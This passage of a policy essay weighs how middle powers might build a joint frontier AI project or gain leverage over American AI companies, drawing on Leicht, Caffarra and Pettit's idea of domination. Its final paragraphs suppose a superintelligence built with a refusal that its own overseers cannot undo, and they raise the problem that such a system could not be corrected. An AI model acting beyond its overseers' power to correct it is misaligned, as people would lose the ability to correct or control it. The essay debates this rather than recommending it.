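The most likely founders are the European Union, Canada and Australia. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees and might get a better offer by negotiating separately with Washington. Because the weaker states also face a commitment problem among themselves, each member would irrevocably commit most of its money, staff and computing power in advance.

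The project would also need American chips. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", under which the members would withhold lithography machines and raw materials if Washington blocked the chip sale. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, would then have a strong reason to lobby for the project. But the coalition would be using its best leverage to get permission to buy chips, and could not use it again to demand access to American models.

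A large coalition could afford the sum, but it may not be enough. Brookings expects five American technology companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026 alone. Leicht considers this comparison misleading because those companies also have to serve billions of customers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in June 2026, however, he expected each six months of delay to add about $100 billion to the cost.

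Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* is more hopeful. It argues that middle powers could probably produce frontier models in the next few years by pooling computing power they already have, are planning or could soon obtain, but that keeping up with the leaders would probably require much more investment.

Holding the coalition together may be harder than training the model. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes growing interest in cooperation and argues that Britain should promote it. *The Chances for a "Middle Powers" Strategic Alignment Don't Look Good* (Dye, 2026) argues that these countries lack the shared ideology that held earlier movements together. A joint model would also compete for their money with other plans. For example, an article in the Taipei Times calls for the European Union to lead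 efforts to close the $60 billion gap left by the dismantling of the American foreign aid agency.

In a reply to Leicht in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj suggests that middle powers first pool their chokepoints to bargain for access to American models. If the coalition collapsed, they would find out without having spent $500 billion. A failed attempt could still hurt them, because it would show Washington which members were easiest to win over.

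Leicht rejects the cheaper alternative of a "fast follower", a company that stays a few months behind the leaders. Leicht argues that if Washington guarded the best models closely, a follower could not copy them and second place would be little use. If Washington sold them freely, middle powers could buy them and would not need a follower. This argument overlooks what happened in June 2026, when foreigners lost access to the best models for less than three weeks and needed a substitute. A slightly weaker model can also improve a buyer's bargaining position, even if the buyer would prefer the best one.

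Leicht does not expect the full project to happen, and favours making the United States and its allies depend on each other. Middle powers would host data centres, sign access agreements and combine American models with their own manufacturing.

### Does leverage mean deeper dependence?

The economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) attacks this preferred strategy in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*. She is responding to an essay in which Leicht argues that allies with factories can capture a share of AI-driven growth and gain leverage over American AI companies. Europe would supply industrial data and expertise, and the American companies would supply the models. Leicht thinks neither side could then exploit the other, because each would need what the other had.

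Caffarra's *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026) replies that the gains go to whichever side has better alternatives. A model built into a factory would take in the factory's designs, prices, trade secrets and customer contracts. Once the factory had reorganised around that model, it could no longer easily switch to another. A contract would not protect it for long, because circumstances change and long-term contracts are hard to enforce. European companies once expected American search engines and app stores to treat them fairly because those platforms needed websites and apps. Caffarra thinks those companies lost out, and that European companies will lose out in the same way with AI.

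Suppose, in a simple bargaining model, that a factory and an AI company can earn 100 together. Each receives what it could earn without the other, plus half of whatever remains.

| Situation | Factory could earn alone | AI company could earn alone | Factory's share | AI company's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before integration | 40 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Only the factory becomes dependent | 10 | 20 | 45 | 55 |
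| Both become dependent | 10 | 0 | 55 | 45 |

Caffarra expects the outcome in the second row, and Leicht hopes for the one in the third. For a single manufacturer, Caffarra's expectation is more convincing, because an AI company with customers in every industry could do without one factory. European industry as a whole would be harder to replace, but only if its companies or governments bargained together. Even in the third row, the factory does worse than it did before integration, unless the partnership makes the total much larger than 100.

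Caffarra wants Europe to build its own computing infrastructure and use more open-weight models. Europe could then still switch suppliers, but many of the best open-weight models are Chinese and the data centres would probably use Nvidia chips. Caffarra's plan would fail if the gap between open and closed models grew so large that European companies could not compete. Leicht's strategy would fail if American companies learned enough from European factories to build their own.

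Some people think both sides exaggerate the change. In *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, Grimm argues that America's control over AI models is no greater than its control over the business software Europe has relied on for decades. The comparison fits most current uses of AI, but it would be less accurate if models took over work that companies could no longer do themselves.

### Free, or only well treated?

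Small Wars Journal (2026) describes the choice facing weaker states by paraphrasing Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, who has contrasted "happy vassals" with "miserable slaves". Pettit counts exposure to another's power to interfere at will as domination, so in his view even the happy vassal is unfree. The strategies above could make a middle power richer and safer, but whether they could also make it free depends on what stops the hegemon from interfering.

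A middle power protected only by the hegemon's restraint is well treated but not free, like Pettit's benevolent colony. Mutual dependence is somewhat better because it lets the weaker state retaliate if the hegemon interferes. That protection shrinks as the hegemon comes to need the weaker state less.

Law can protect weaker states better if the stronger state cannot change or ignore it alone. In 2019 the European Union's highest court ruled for Austria against Germany, whose planned motorway toll discriminated against foreign drivers, and Germany dropped the plan. Germany obeyed partly because it had much to lose from breaking up the system. A hegemon with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore a ruling against it, so a treaty would protect other states only as long as the hegemon chose to comply.

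A refusal built into superintelligence would be different because it could remove the hegemon's ability to interfere. If nobody in Washington could undo it, the United States would no longer dominate its allies through that system by Pettit's test. But the system itself might dominate them instead. The allies would be free only if it could not interfere with them at its own discretion either, and they would need some way to correct it if it misunderstood its instructions. But if people could correct the refusal, the strongest of them might also be able to remove it.

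Its designers would also have to decide what counted as crushing another state. An invasion clearly would, but a tariff or an order like the one that cut off foreign users in June 2026 might not. Forethought suggests that developers could also train superintelligence to guarantee other countries equal access to frontier AI. Without such a guarantee, an AI that refused to attack Canada might still help an American president decide which medicines Canadians could buy.
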